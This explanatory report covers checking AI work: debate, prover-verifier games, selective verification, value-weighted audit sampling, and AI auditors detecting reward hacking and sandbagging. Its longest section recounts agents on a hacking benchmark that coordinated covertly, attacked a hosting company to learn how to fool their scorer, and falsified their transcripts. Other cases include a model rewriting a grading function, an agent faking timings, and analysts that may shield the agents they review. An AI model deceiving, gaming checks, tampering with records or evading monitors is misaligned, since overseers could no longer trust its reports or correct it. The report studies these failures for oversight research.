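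The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to impose limits of 50 to 150 words, which also restrict what an honest critic can explain. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply in that setting improved the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy. Replies may therefore be worth including during training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests of existing models.

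### Prover-verifier games

A developer can also help a weak verifier by training the strong model to write answers that are easier to check, a quality researchers call legibility. Training a model only to be correct can reduce legibility. When OpenAI trained a model this way on school mathematics problems, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions.

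Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, describe OpenAI's remedy, which adapts a game that other researchers had proposed in 2021. The prover is a large model from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier is a small one that took about a thousandth as much computing to train initially. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program marks each one right or wrong.
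2. The researchers train the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin the next round from the original versions of both models.

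The reward compares each solution's score with the average for its batch. If a solution scores 0.8 above average, the prover gains 0.8 when the solution suits the prover's role and loses 0.8 when it doesn't. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, so the helpful prover is penalized even for a correct solution if the verifier doesn't score it above average.

In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution set up the right calculation but claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, the arithmetic was correct, but the solution had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75. Kirchner and colleagues found that the mistakes in sneaky solutions generally went from obvious to more subtle as the verifier improved.

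The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack it, and these needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. In theory, an equilibrium of the game gives a verifier that is complete and sound, but training in practice does not guarantee this. The researchers also tested only a few kinds of attack.

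### What people could check, and the cost in accuracy

To find out whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. They excluded four people whose answers were no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, people judged these solutions as accurately as those from the original model, which was much worse at mathematics.

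The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People found them harder to judge in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers.

The prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, describe it as roughly 60% accuracy instead of 80%. The method also needs problems with known answers, and OpenAI tested it on only one fairly easy kind of mathematics.

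Kirchner and colleagues had suggested separating the two goals, and Kim and Lee tried this. They first trained a solver to get the right answer, then trained a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. If the solver was wrong, the translator lost reward for making the solution convincing. The experiment used small models on school mathematics:

| Model | Accuracy |
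|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator avoided almost all of the loss, but the comparison may exaggerate its advantage. Kim and Lee note that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

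More accurate models do not necessarily produce reasoning that weaker ones can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models for *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They showed a small model progressively longer parts of each one and recorded how often it reached the right answer. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the small model (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh on this measure, while Kimi K2 Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first.

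The measure partly predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it was less useful for reasoning that depended on facts. A small model may reach the right answer without being able to check the argument, because the text states the answer early. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by removing the parts in which the answer had already appeared, and the ranking stayed broadly the same.

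## Matching the check to the consequences of an error

A small model can score every answer a stronger model writes, but some of its scores will be misleading. An expert makes fewer mistakes but can't read every answer, so an auditor who can use both has to decide which answers the expert should see.

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for this decision and use it to build an algorithm called Selective Strong Verification. A check that takes few resources gives each output a score between 0 and 1. Depending on the score, the auditor accepts the output, rejects it, or runs a more resource-intensive check and follows its verdict.

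### Deriving the two thresholds

Suppose that an output with a score of w is correct with probability w. Let the cost of an expensive check be 1, and measure other costs against it. Accepting a wrong output costs a, and rejecting a correct one costs b. The expected costs of the three actions are:

- accept: a(1 − w)
- reject: bw
- expensive check: 1

Accepting the output leads to a smaller loss than running the expensive check when w is above 1 − 1/a, and so does rejecting it when w is below 1/b. Between these thresholds, the expensive check is the best choice.

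Kiyani and colleagues attach their penalties to error rates rather than to single errors. Suppose that 20% of outputs are wrong, and the penalties are 4 for the false acceptance rate and 2 for the false rejection rate. The false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong outputs, so accepting one wrong output carries a penalty of 4/0.2, or 20 expensive checks. The false rejection rate is a share of the correct outputs, so rejecting one correct output carries a penalty of 2/0.8, or 2.5 expensive checks. The auditor should therefore accept an output if its probability of being correct is above 0.95 and reject it if that probability is below 0.40.

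| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14 | 0.75 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.60 | 8 | 1.5 | 1 | Check |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 | Check |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 2.43 | 1 | Accept |

An output that is 90% likely to be correct still needs an expensive check, because accepting it unchecked carries an expected loss of 2 (a one-in-ten chance of losing 20), while the check costs 1. If the penalty for false acceptance, a, rises tenfold to 200, the upper threshold rises to 0.995 and the lower threshold stays at 0.40.

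If errors cost little, the thresholds cross and no score justifies the expensive check. For example, when either kind of error costs 1.5, accepting or rejecting an output with a score of 0.5 at random has an expected cost of 0.75, which is less than the price of the check.

### Calibration and sharpness

The derivation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the outputs with score p are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make a cheap verifier useful. If 80% of outputs are correct, a verifier that gives every output a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated. But 0.8 lies between the two thresholds, so the auditor must run the expensive check on every output.

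The scores also need to be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1. Suppose another calibrated verifier gives 0.98 to four-fifths of the outputs and 0.08 to the rest. The auditor can accept the first group at a cost of 0.4 each and reject the second at 0.2 each. The average cost is then 0.36 per output instead of 1, with no expensive checks. With the tenfold penalty, 0.98 is below the new threshold, so the auditor has to check the first group and the average cost rises to 0.84.

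Sharp but badly calibrated scores are dangerous, especially when the penalty is high. If outputs with a score of 0.996 are correct only 98% of the time, the expected loss from accepting one under the tenfold penalty is 4, not the 0.8 that the score implies. By the 3/n rule, confirming that at least 99.5% of such outputs are correct takes about 600 expensive checks that find no errors.

Kiyani and colleagues measured both properties on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek-Chat scored them. At level 2, the scores were on average 0.467 away from 0.5, out of a possible 0.5. Correct solutions averaged 0.90 and wrong ones 0.33. At level 5, the average distance fell to 0.358, and the averages for correct and wrong solutions were closer together, at 0.64 and 0.26. Calibration was imperfect even at level 2, where 92% of solutions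 were correct but the average score works out to about 0.86.

### Adjusting the thresholds during use

Selective Strong Verification does not assume calibrated scores. The auditor chooses the false acceptance and false rejection rates they are willing to tolerate, and the algorithm learns thresholds that meet them:

1. The cheap verifier scores an output.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, the expensive check decides.
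3. If the score is outside them, the algorithm usually accepts or rejects the output at once. With a small probability, it orders an expensive check anyway and follows the verdict.
4. After each expensive check, the algorithm adjusts its thresholds.

When an expensive check finds a wrong output, the upper threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q if the output scored above it and falls by ηα/q if not. Here α is the target for false acceptances, η is the step size, and q is the probability that an output in the same score range gets an expensive check. With α = 5%, the rises and falls balance when 5% of wrong outputs score above the threshold. Correct outputs move the lower threshold in the same way.

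Dividing by q compensates for mistakes that nobody sees. If the algorithm checks one in ten of the outputs it is ready to accept, each mistake it finds represents about ten in total. With η = 0.01, finding one such mistake raises the threshold by 0.095, whereas a wrong output between the thresholds lowers it by 0.0005.

The random checks in step 3 are necessary because the algorithm would otherwise get no evidence about its most confident decisions. If the weaker verifier gave every output 0.99, the algorithm could accept them all and never run the stronger check that would reveal the errors.

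Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false acceptance rate after N wrong outputs is no more than α plus

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

where q is now the smallest probability of a random check. A matching bound applies to false rejections. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, the cheap verifier or the order of the tasks, and later tasks may depend on earlier verdicts. It does require that nobody can predict the random checks. It also treats the expensive check as the definition of correctness, so an expert's mistakes fall outside the guarantee.

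The bound is loose for short runs. With α = 5%, η = 0.01, q = 10% and δ = 5%, it allows a false acceptance rate of 48% after 1,000 wrong outputs and 8% after 100,000. More frequent random checks tighten the bound but require more work.

### Results on mathematics and puzzles

The error rates in the experiments stayed much closer to their targets than the bound requires. With both targets at 5% on MATH, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%. On level 5 problems, the system solved 60% with two expensive checks per problem. When it ran the expensive check on every proposed solution, it solved 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem.

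In a second test, GPT-4o-mini filled in four-by-four Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. One wrong digit can make a puzzle impossible to finish.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Every move checked | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| No expensive checks | 33.6% | 0 |

With the 1% target, the system used 46% fewer resource-intensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. But in both tests, the verifiers doing these checks had the correct answers, which an expert reviewing new work would not have.

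The choice of weak verifier also matters. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, ran Selective Strong Verification on 400 MATH problems with two small Qwen models as weak verifiers. The false acceptance rates were 77% and 58%, against a target of 20%. The verifiers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, and the run was too short for the theorem to guarantee much.

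Hajihashemi and Shen's own method learns which verifier to use as the tasks change, and combines that verifier's score with how often the model's other answers to the same question agree. It reached a false acceptance rate of 16.5% at a slightly lower total cost. They attribute the gain to several changes together, so the result does not show how much came from switching verifiers.

### What an average error rate can hide

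Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses only the score, so it controls error rates only on average. Suppose a medical assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers, and the 100 about drug doses are the most dangerous. If the algorithm accepts 50 of the wrong doses and none of the other wrong answers, it meets a target of accepting at most 5% of wrong answers, but it has accepted half of the most dangerous ones.

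The algorithm also counts every false acceptance equally, whether the error is a misspelt name or a fatal dose. An auditor who can estimate the stakes of each output can instead apply the original derivation to one output at a time. If an expensive check costs c and accepting a wrong output loses L, the auditor should accept without checking only above 1 − c/L. For a check that costs $10, this gives:

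| Loss if the output is wrong | Score needed to accept without an expensive check |
|---|---|
| $50 | 0.80 |
| $2,000 | 0.995 |
| $100,000 | 0.9999 |

Showing that a cheap verifier is right 99.99% of the time would take about 30,000 expensive checks that find no errors in its verdicts. Most auditors would find it more practical to run the expensive check on every output with $100,000 at stake.

### Sampling in proportion to value

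Financial auditors can concentrate on large items without a score from a simple verifier. In monetary-unit sampling, they select individual dollars and then examine the items that contain them. This gives larger items a greater chance of selection, which can reduce the number of checks needed, according to Australia's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (AUASB, 2021).

Suppose an AI system has approved 900 insurance payments worth $1 million in total, including five of $60,000 each, and a reviewer has time to check 40. Dividing $1 million by 40 gives an interval of $25,000. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of EU funding programmes, requires auditors who calculate an interval this way to check nearly every item above it. The reviewer checks all five $60,000 payments, which leaves 35 checks for the other $700,000, or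 one for every $20,000.

The reviewer lines up the remaining payments and numbers their dollars from 1 to 700,000. The reviewer then picks a random starting dollar between 1 and 20,000, say 7,300, selects every 20,000th dollar after it (27,300, 47,300 and so on), and checks the payments that contain the selected dollars, including the first. A $4,000 payment covers a fifth of a 20,000-dollar interval, so it has a 20% chance of being selected.

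| Payment | Number of payments | Chance of a check | Chance if all payments were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 5 | 100% | 4.4% |
| $4,000 | 95 | 20% | 4.4% |
| $400 | 800 | 2% | 4.4% |

Each selected dollar represents $20,000. If a $4,000 payment should have been $3,000, a quarter of it was wrong, so the reviewer projects an error of $5,000 onto the whole group. If all 35 selections are correct, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about $60,000 on the errors in the remaining $700,000.

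Election auditors also check more heavily where errors could be larger. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling batches of ballots in proportion to a bound on the error each could contain. Financial auditors use an account's reported dollar value as the bound, according to the paper.

An AI system's predictions can reduce the number of items that need to be audited. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a payment's chance of selection increases with both its value and its predicted error. The method corrects for these unequal chances by dividing each audited error by the payment's chance of selection. Bad predictions can make the audit longer but do not invalidate its conclusion.

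The auditor uses an imaginary betting game to decide when to stop checking. To test whether 10% of the money is misstated, the auditor starts with $1 and bets on the result of each check at odds that would be fair if 10% were correct. A fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so reaching $20 rules out 10% with 95% confidence. The auditor plays such a game for every possible percentage and stops when the percentages not yet ruled out span a narrow enough range.

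Complete certainty requires far more checking. An auditor who wants to be certain of the misstated share of the money to within 5 percentage points has to check the largest payments first, until only $50,000 remains unchecked. In the insurance example, this means checking 775 of the 900 payments.

Value-weighted sampling can miss errors that make a recorded amount too small. If the AI system wrongly denies a $60,000 claim, the payment is zero, so the claim has no chance of being selected. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, explains that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling only recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, they could look in shipping documents. A reviewer of insurance decisions should sample from the claims customers submitted, weighted by the amount claimed. This also prevents the AI system from influencing the sample through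 the amounts it approves.

### Buying the cheapest informative check first

An auditor can often check one output in several ways. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent compares its new method with an older one using scores from different versions of a test. Comparing the settings files reveals the error in about three seconds, while rerunning the new method takes 40 minutes on a GPU and doesn't reveal it.

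The best order depends on how long each check takes and its chance of finding a fault. Suppose the comparison takes 3 seconds and finds a fault in 5% of reports, while the rerun takes 2,400 seconds and independently finds a fault in 20%. If the auditor stops at the first fault, starting with the comparison takes an average of 3 + 0.95 × 2,400, or 2,283 seconds. Starting with the rerun takes 2,400 + 0.8 × 3, or about 2,402 seconds. In general, the auditor should start with the check that has the lowest time divided by its chance of finding a fault, and leave any check that never finds a fault until last.

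*HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools for detecting false citations. Rule-based tools cost about a hundredth as much per reference as language models, but a tool that only looked up each article's identifier caught 57% of the easiest false citations and about 10% of the harder ones.

Passing the quick checks should not exempt an output from the thorough ones. Qian and Ge point out that the audited system produces the claims, logs and citations that the auditor examines, so it can shape them to look easy to verify. Thorough checks on a random sample of outputs that passed every other check can reveal whether this is happening.

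### When the auditor misjudges the stakes

All these methods rely on an estimate of what an error would cost. Suppose an output has a calibrated score of 0.99 and the auditor thinks an error would cost $500. The expected loss is $5, so a $10 check seems wasteful. If the real cost is $50,000, the expected loss is $500. Overestimating the stakes wastes at most the price of a check, while underestimating them can cost many times more, so the auditor should use the higher estimate when in doubt.

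The audited system should not set the estimates that determine how closely the auditor examines its work. A system that labels a change to a payment program as routine could make the auditor less likely to check that change. AUASB requires auditors to give every item in the population they are sampling some chance of selection. For AI outputs, this means occasionally checking work labeled low-risk, including whether the label is correct.

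### Small errors that add up

If an error costs at most $5, a $10 check is never worthwhile for that output alone. But if an AI system makes a million such decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, the total loss can reach $100,000. Checking 500 at random costs $5,000 and will find about ten errors, which gives a rough estimate of the error rate across all the decisions. The threshold rule omits this benefit because it counts only a check's value for the output examined.

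Auditors therefore look for large individual errors and also set a limit on the total error. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The auditor projects a total of $60,000 for all the items and compares it with the tolerable total. AUASB adds that if the errors have a common feature, such as a location or type of transaction, the auditor may examine every item that shares it. An AI system may repeat one mistake in thousands of outputs, so finding a few instances can lead to all of them being corrected.

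### Irreversible actions

Checking a sample of outputs after the fact works when someone can correct the errors it reveals, or when the errors it misses are tolerable. Neither condition holds if an AI agent can delete the only copy of a hospital's records. A spot check would probably miss that one deletion among thousands of actions, and finding it wouldn't bring the records back.

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item that is too risky to leave to sampling, such as one whose error alone could exceed the total error they can tolerate. If an action is irreversible, the check also has to happen before the action takes effect.

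Even checking everything may not be enough. Suppose ten of the agent's deletions would be catastrophic, and an expert who reviews every deletion has a 5% chance of missing each of those ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The hospital could reduce the danger further by keeping deleted files for 30 days. Most mistakes would then be reversible, and fewer actions would need a perfect check.

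## Investigating 1,200 agents with AI analysts

After AI agents cause harm, auditors may have to work out what happened from records too long for anyone to read. They can have other AI models read the records, but must then decide how much to trust those models' reports. Three researchers faced this problem in the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve by the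 permitted method. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They visited OpenAI three times, for two days each, between 30 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for running OpenAI's models. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

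They had two main sources:

- over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, in about 1.2 million separate entries
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning

Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

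The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often directed other agents. They ran 12 searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each search, the model went through every transcript, listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the others, looked up the context and wrote a report. Because the transcripts were about hacking, filters had interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI switched them off. It also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

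The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from three of the 12 searches. They still think that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

### Why spot checks were hard

Wijk and colleagues checked the analysts' work by reading messages and parts of transcripts themselves. A single message or line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of surrounding text. The analysts' reports were also long, hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. As a result, the investigators had to defer to the analysts much of the time.

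An AI analyst had selected most of the passages the investigators read. Reading these can show that an analyst misdescribed a passage, but not that it overlooked a more important one. To find omissions, a person has to read passages chosen at random, and the investigators had time to read only some of those.

A person can still add a lot by reading what the AI analysts select. In an Anthropic experiment, an automated auditor working alone identified only one of three models that were sabotaging their work. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

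Some of the work was easier to check. To find out whether OpenAI had supplied all the relevant transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and told an analyst to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. On the second visit they had only about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst found the writers of three of those. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found the writers of six. By either count, most of the relevant transcripts were missing, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set.

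On the third visit, the analyst traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and linked six more to a likely writer. That left one failure in 100, so the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of messages from agents in the set is about 95%. This check suits a weak verifier because a person can confirm an exact match by comparing the two texts, and a missed match only makes the set look less complete than it is.

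The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so an analyst wrote a program to estimate the times from occasions when an agent had looked at a clock. The investigators also tested these estimates by hiding about 139,000 of the known times, one at a time, and having the program predict each one. The median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The known times tended to be close together, so the test provides less evidence about the program's accuracy over long stretches without any.

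### Errors found late

Other mistakes went unnoticed for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a graph for an early draft. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Until the third visit, the investigators themselves thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, and usually referred to one that had organised much of the work.

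The most serious omission was in an early search for deception, which missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this during follow-up work on their last visit and added a search for it, but that search still missed falsified entries by the agent that had started the message board.

Results could also depend heavily on the wording of a search. With a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser definitions gave about 50%.

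Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They expect that other errors remain, and are less confident in this account than in their accounts of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

### Sympathetic or dishonest analysts

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding title, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the conduct sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

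Both analysts ran on the same model, so the second was a poor check on any bias they shared, like a software test written by the model that wrote the program. The investigators worry that their report may make the agents seem more honest, impressive, and coordinated than they were.

The investigators also state that their methods were "not robust" to analysts that deliberately misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and its agents had cooperated extensively in activity they knew was not allowed. Reading about this cooperation could have made an analyst more inclined to protect the agents. The investigators did not notice any lies in the analysis, but are not confident they would have noticed them.

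A person can look up a passage that an analyst quotes as evidence that something happened, but a report that something never happened is much harder to check, and a dishonest analyst could leave the evidence out. For example, the search for agents that thought of warning a human found at most six, none of which acted on the idea. Readers have to trust that GPT-5.6 Sol did not overlook or conceal any others.

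Greenblatt described the audit as a "slop-vestigation", and *How good are slop vestigators* measures how well models do such work alone. The researchers gave twelve models the logs of a different message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on a German wiki. They scored each model's report against one by human investigators. The share of the human findings it included counted for 70% of the score, and the quality of its summary counted for 30%. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, at 51.5%, although in some runs it refused to continue and a weaker model took over. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with a ten-minute limit and 48.6% with a two-hour limit.

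OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from an AI company, even after the researchers changed the logs to point to Anthropic. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that models protected their own maker. Because the models received a fixed set of logs, the test did not measure whether they would notice missing evidence.

### Checking the records themselves

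An analyst that reads a transcript perfectly will still be wrong if the transcript is false. In at least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), the investigators found entries that did not show what the agent had really done. All were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably higher because the search missed some cases.

More skilful falsification would be harder to see, so the investigators can't rule it out. They consider it unlikely because these tests were crude, and they would have expected to find attempts of intermediate quality between these and a method that left no trace. Many agents also tried to change earlier entries in their transcripts, but the investigators found none that succeeded during the period they studied.

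The message board had a similar weakness. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, some agents had administrator access that could have let them edit or delete messages. Comparing messages with transcripts would reveal some edits, because the altered text would differ from what the transcript shows the agent posting. Deleted messages wouldn't appear in a sample taken from the board, so to look for them, an auditor would have to start from the transcripts and check that each message recorded there is still on the board.

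Committing to a hash of each entry as soon as it is written would expose later changes. But to catch an entry that was false from the start, the auditor needs a second record that the agent can't influence.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model to study how concealment affects deterrence. In the model, a developer can deter misconduct with rare random audits and large penalties if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance what the auditor will check. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make misconduct less rewarding or concealment harder. Stronger auditing can also lead the agents it fails to deter to hide their misconduct better. At OpenAI, the agents tried to disguise how they had obtained their answers because they expected a check that the company's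 scorer did not perform.

### Testing AI auditors on labelled transcripts

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides labelled transcripts for testing AI auditors. The 10,919 transcripts come from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. The rest appeared harmless, but METR estimates that 6% of their labels are wrong.

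The two main kinds of misconduct in the collection are reward hacking, which here means getting a good score by breaking the rules of the task, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking but none for most kinds of sandbagging. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and used another model to remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning. The resulting examples are often more obvious than real sandbagging might be.

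An AI auditor reads each transcript in sections and scores it from 0 to 10 for signs of misconduct. The researchers then choose a score threshold that limits the false alarm rate, the share of harmless transcripts that are wrongly flagged. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best AI auditors in 2025 caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

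In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Andy Hall and Dan Thompson repeated the test in October 2026. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the instructions close to METR's so they could compare the results. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task, though different instructions might have changed that.

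At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (98% for GPT-5) and 71 to 81% of the sandbagging, according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. It is unclear why GPT-5 did so much better on reward hacking than METR's auditors had a year earlier. METR released only 7,179 of the transcripts, so the two tests may have covered different cases. With so few examples, a handful can also shift the rate by several points.

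All the auditors caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the grading function so that every answer would pass. Hall and Thompson also describe trickier cases that the auditors missed, but missed cases are not always subtle. In METR's original test, an agent told to make a program run faster instead changed the clock so that the program appeared to take a thousandth of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

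The detection rates apply only to misconduct that someone had already discovered or deliberately produced. METR found its natural examples through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the test probably lacks cheating that left no such signs. Some sandbagging may also be invisible in a single transcript. If a model imitates a weaker model, an auditor might need to compare its results across many tasks.

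### False alarms in 100,000 transcripts

A company with many agents could soon have 100,000 transcripts to check. Suppose 2% of them, or 2,000, contain misconduct, which is a realistic rate for some behaviours. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) used AI to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. She found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in around 2%, though the two groups may overlap.

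An auditor that detects 98% of bad transcripts catches 1,960 and misses 40. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 harmless ones. People then have 6,860 transcripts to review, and fewer than three in ten contain misconduct. If each review takes 15 minutes, one person would need 1,715 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, to review them all.

The rarer the misconduct, the smaller the share of flags that are right:

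| Share of transcripts that are bad | Bad ones caught | Bad ones missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 200 | 4,500 | 68.5% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 40 | 4,900 | 28.6% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

At the 80% detection rate for sandbagging, the auditor would catch 1,600 of 2,000 bad transcripts, miss 400, and raise the same 4,900 false alarms. OpenTools reports a lower ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. If 2% of transcripts were bad, the false alarm rate would be about 3%.

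A second model can reduce the number of reviews by checking everything the first one flags. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to be sceptical of the cases that the first check had marked as severe. Suppose a second check dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real cases. That would leave 490 false alarms and 1,862 real cases, so 79% of the remaining flags would be right, but the two checks together would miss 138 bad transcripts.

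### Counting misconduct and catching every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that the AI auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but do not seem adequate when an auditor has to catch nearly every instance.

The number of flags alone is a poor estimate. In the example, the auditor flags 6.86% of transcripts when only 2% are bad. If q is the share it flags, r the false alarm rate and a the share of bad transcripts it misses, the true share of bad transcripts is

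(q − r) / (1 − r − a)

Here this gives (0.0686 − 0.05) / 0.93, or 2%. But a small error in r changes the result a lot. If the researchers believe the false alarm rate is 6% when it is 5%, they will get 0.9% instead of 2%.

Human spot checks give a safer estimate. Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen flagged transcripts and find misconduct in 86. With a margin of error of about five percentage points, this implies roughly 1,600 to 2,300 bad transcripts among all those flagged. If they then read 300 unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, the 3/n rule implies that at most about 1% of the 93,140 unflagged transcripts, or 930, are bad. So 600 readings are enough to show that between 1.6% and 3.2% of all the transcripts contain misconduct.

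Finding the 40 missed cases would take far more work. Reviewers would have to read about 6,700 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and nearly all 93,140 to be confident of finding all 40.

The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack in the OpenAI incident would change little if the analysts had misjudged a few transcripts. But the finding that no agent tried to warn a human or succeeded in erasing its earlier actions could be wrong if they missed a single transcript.

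## Judging alignment research done by AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers propose having AI systems do most of this work while people or weaker models check the results. A mistake in checking could lead a company to release a dangerous system, believing the research had shown it to be safe.

### The case for automating the research

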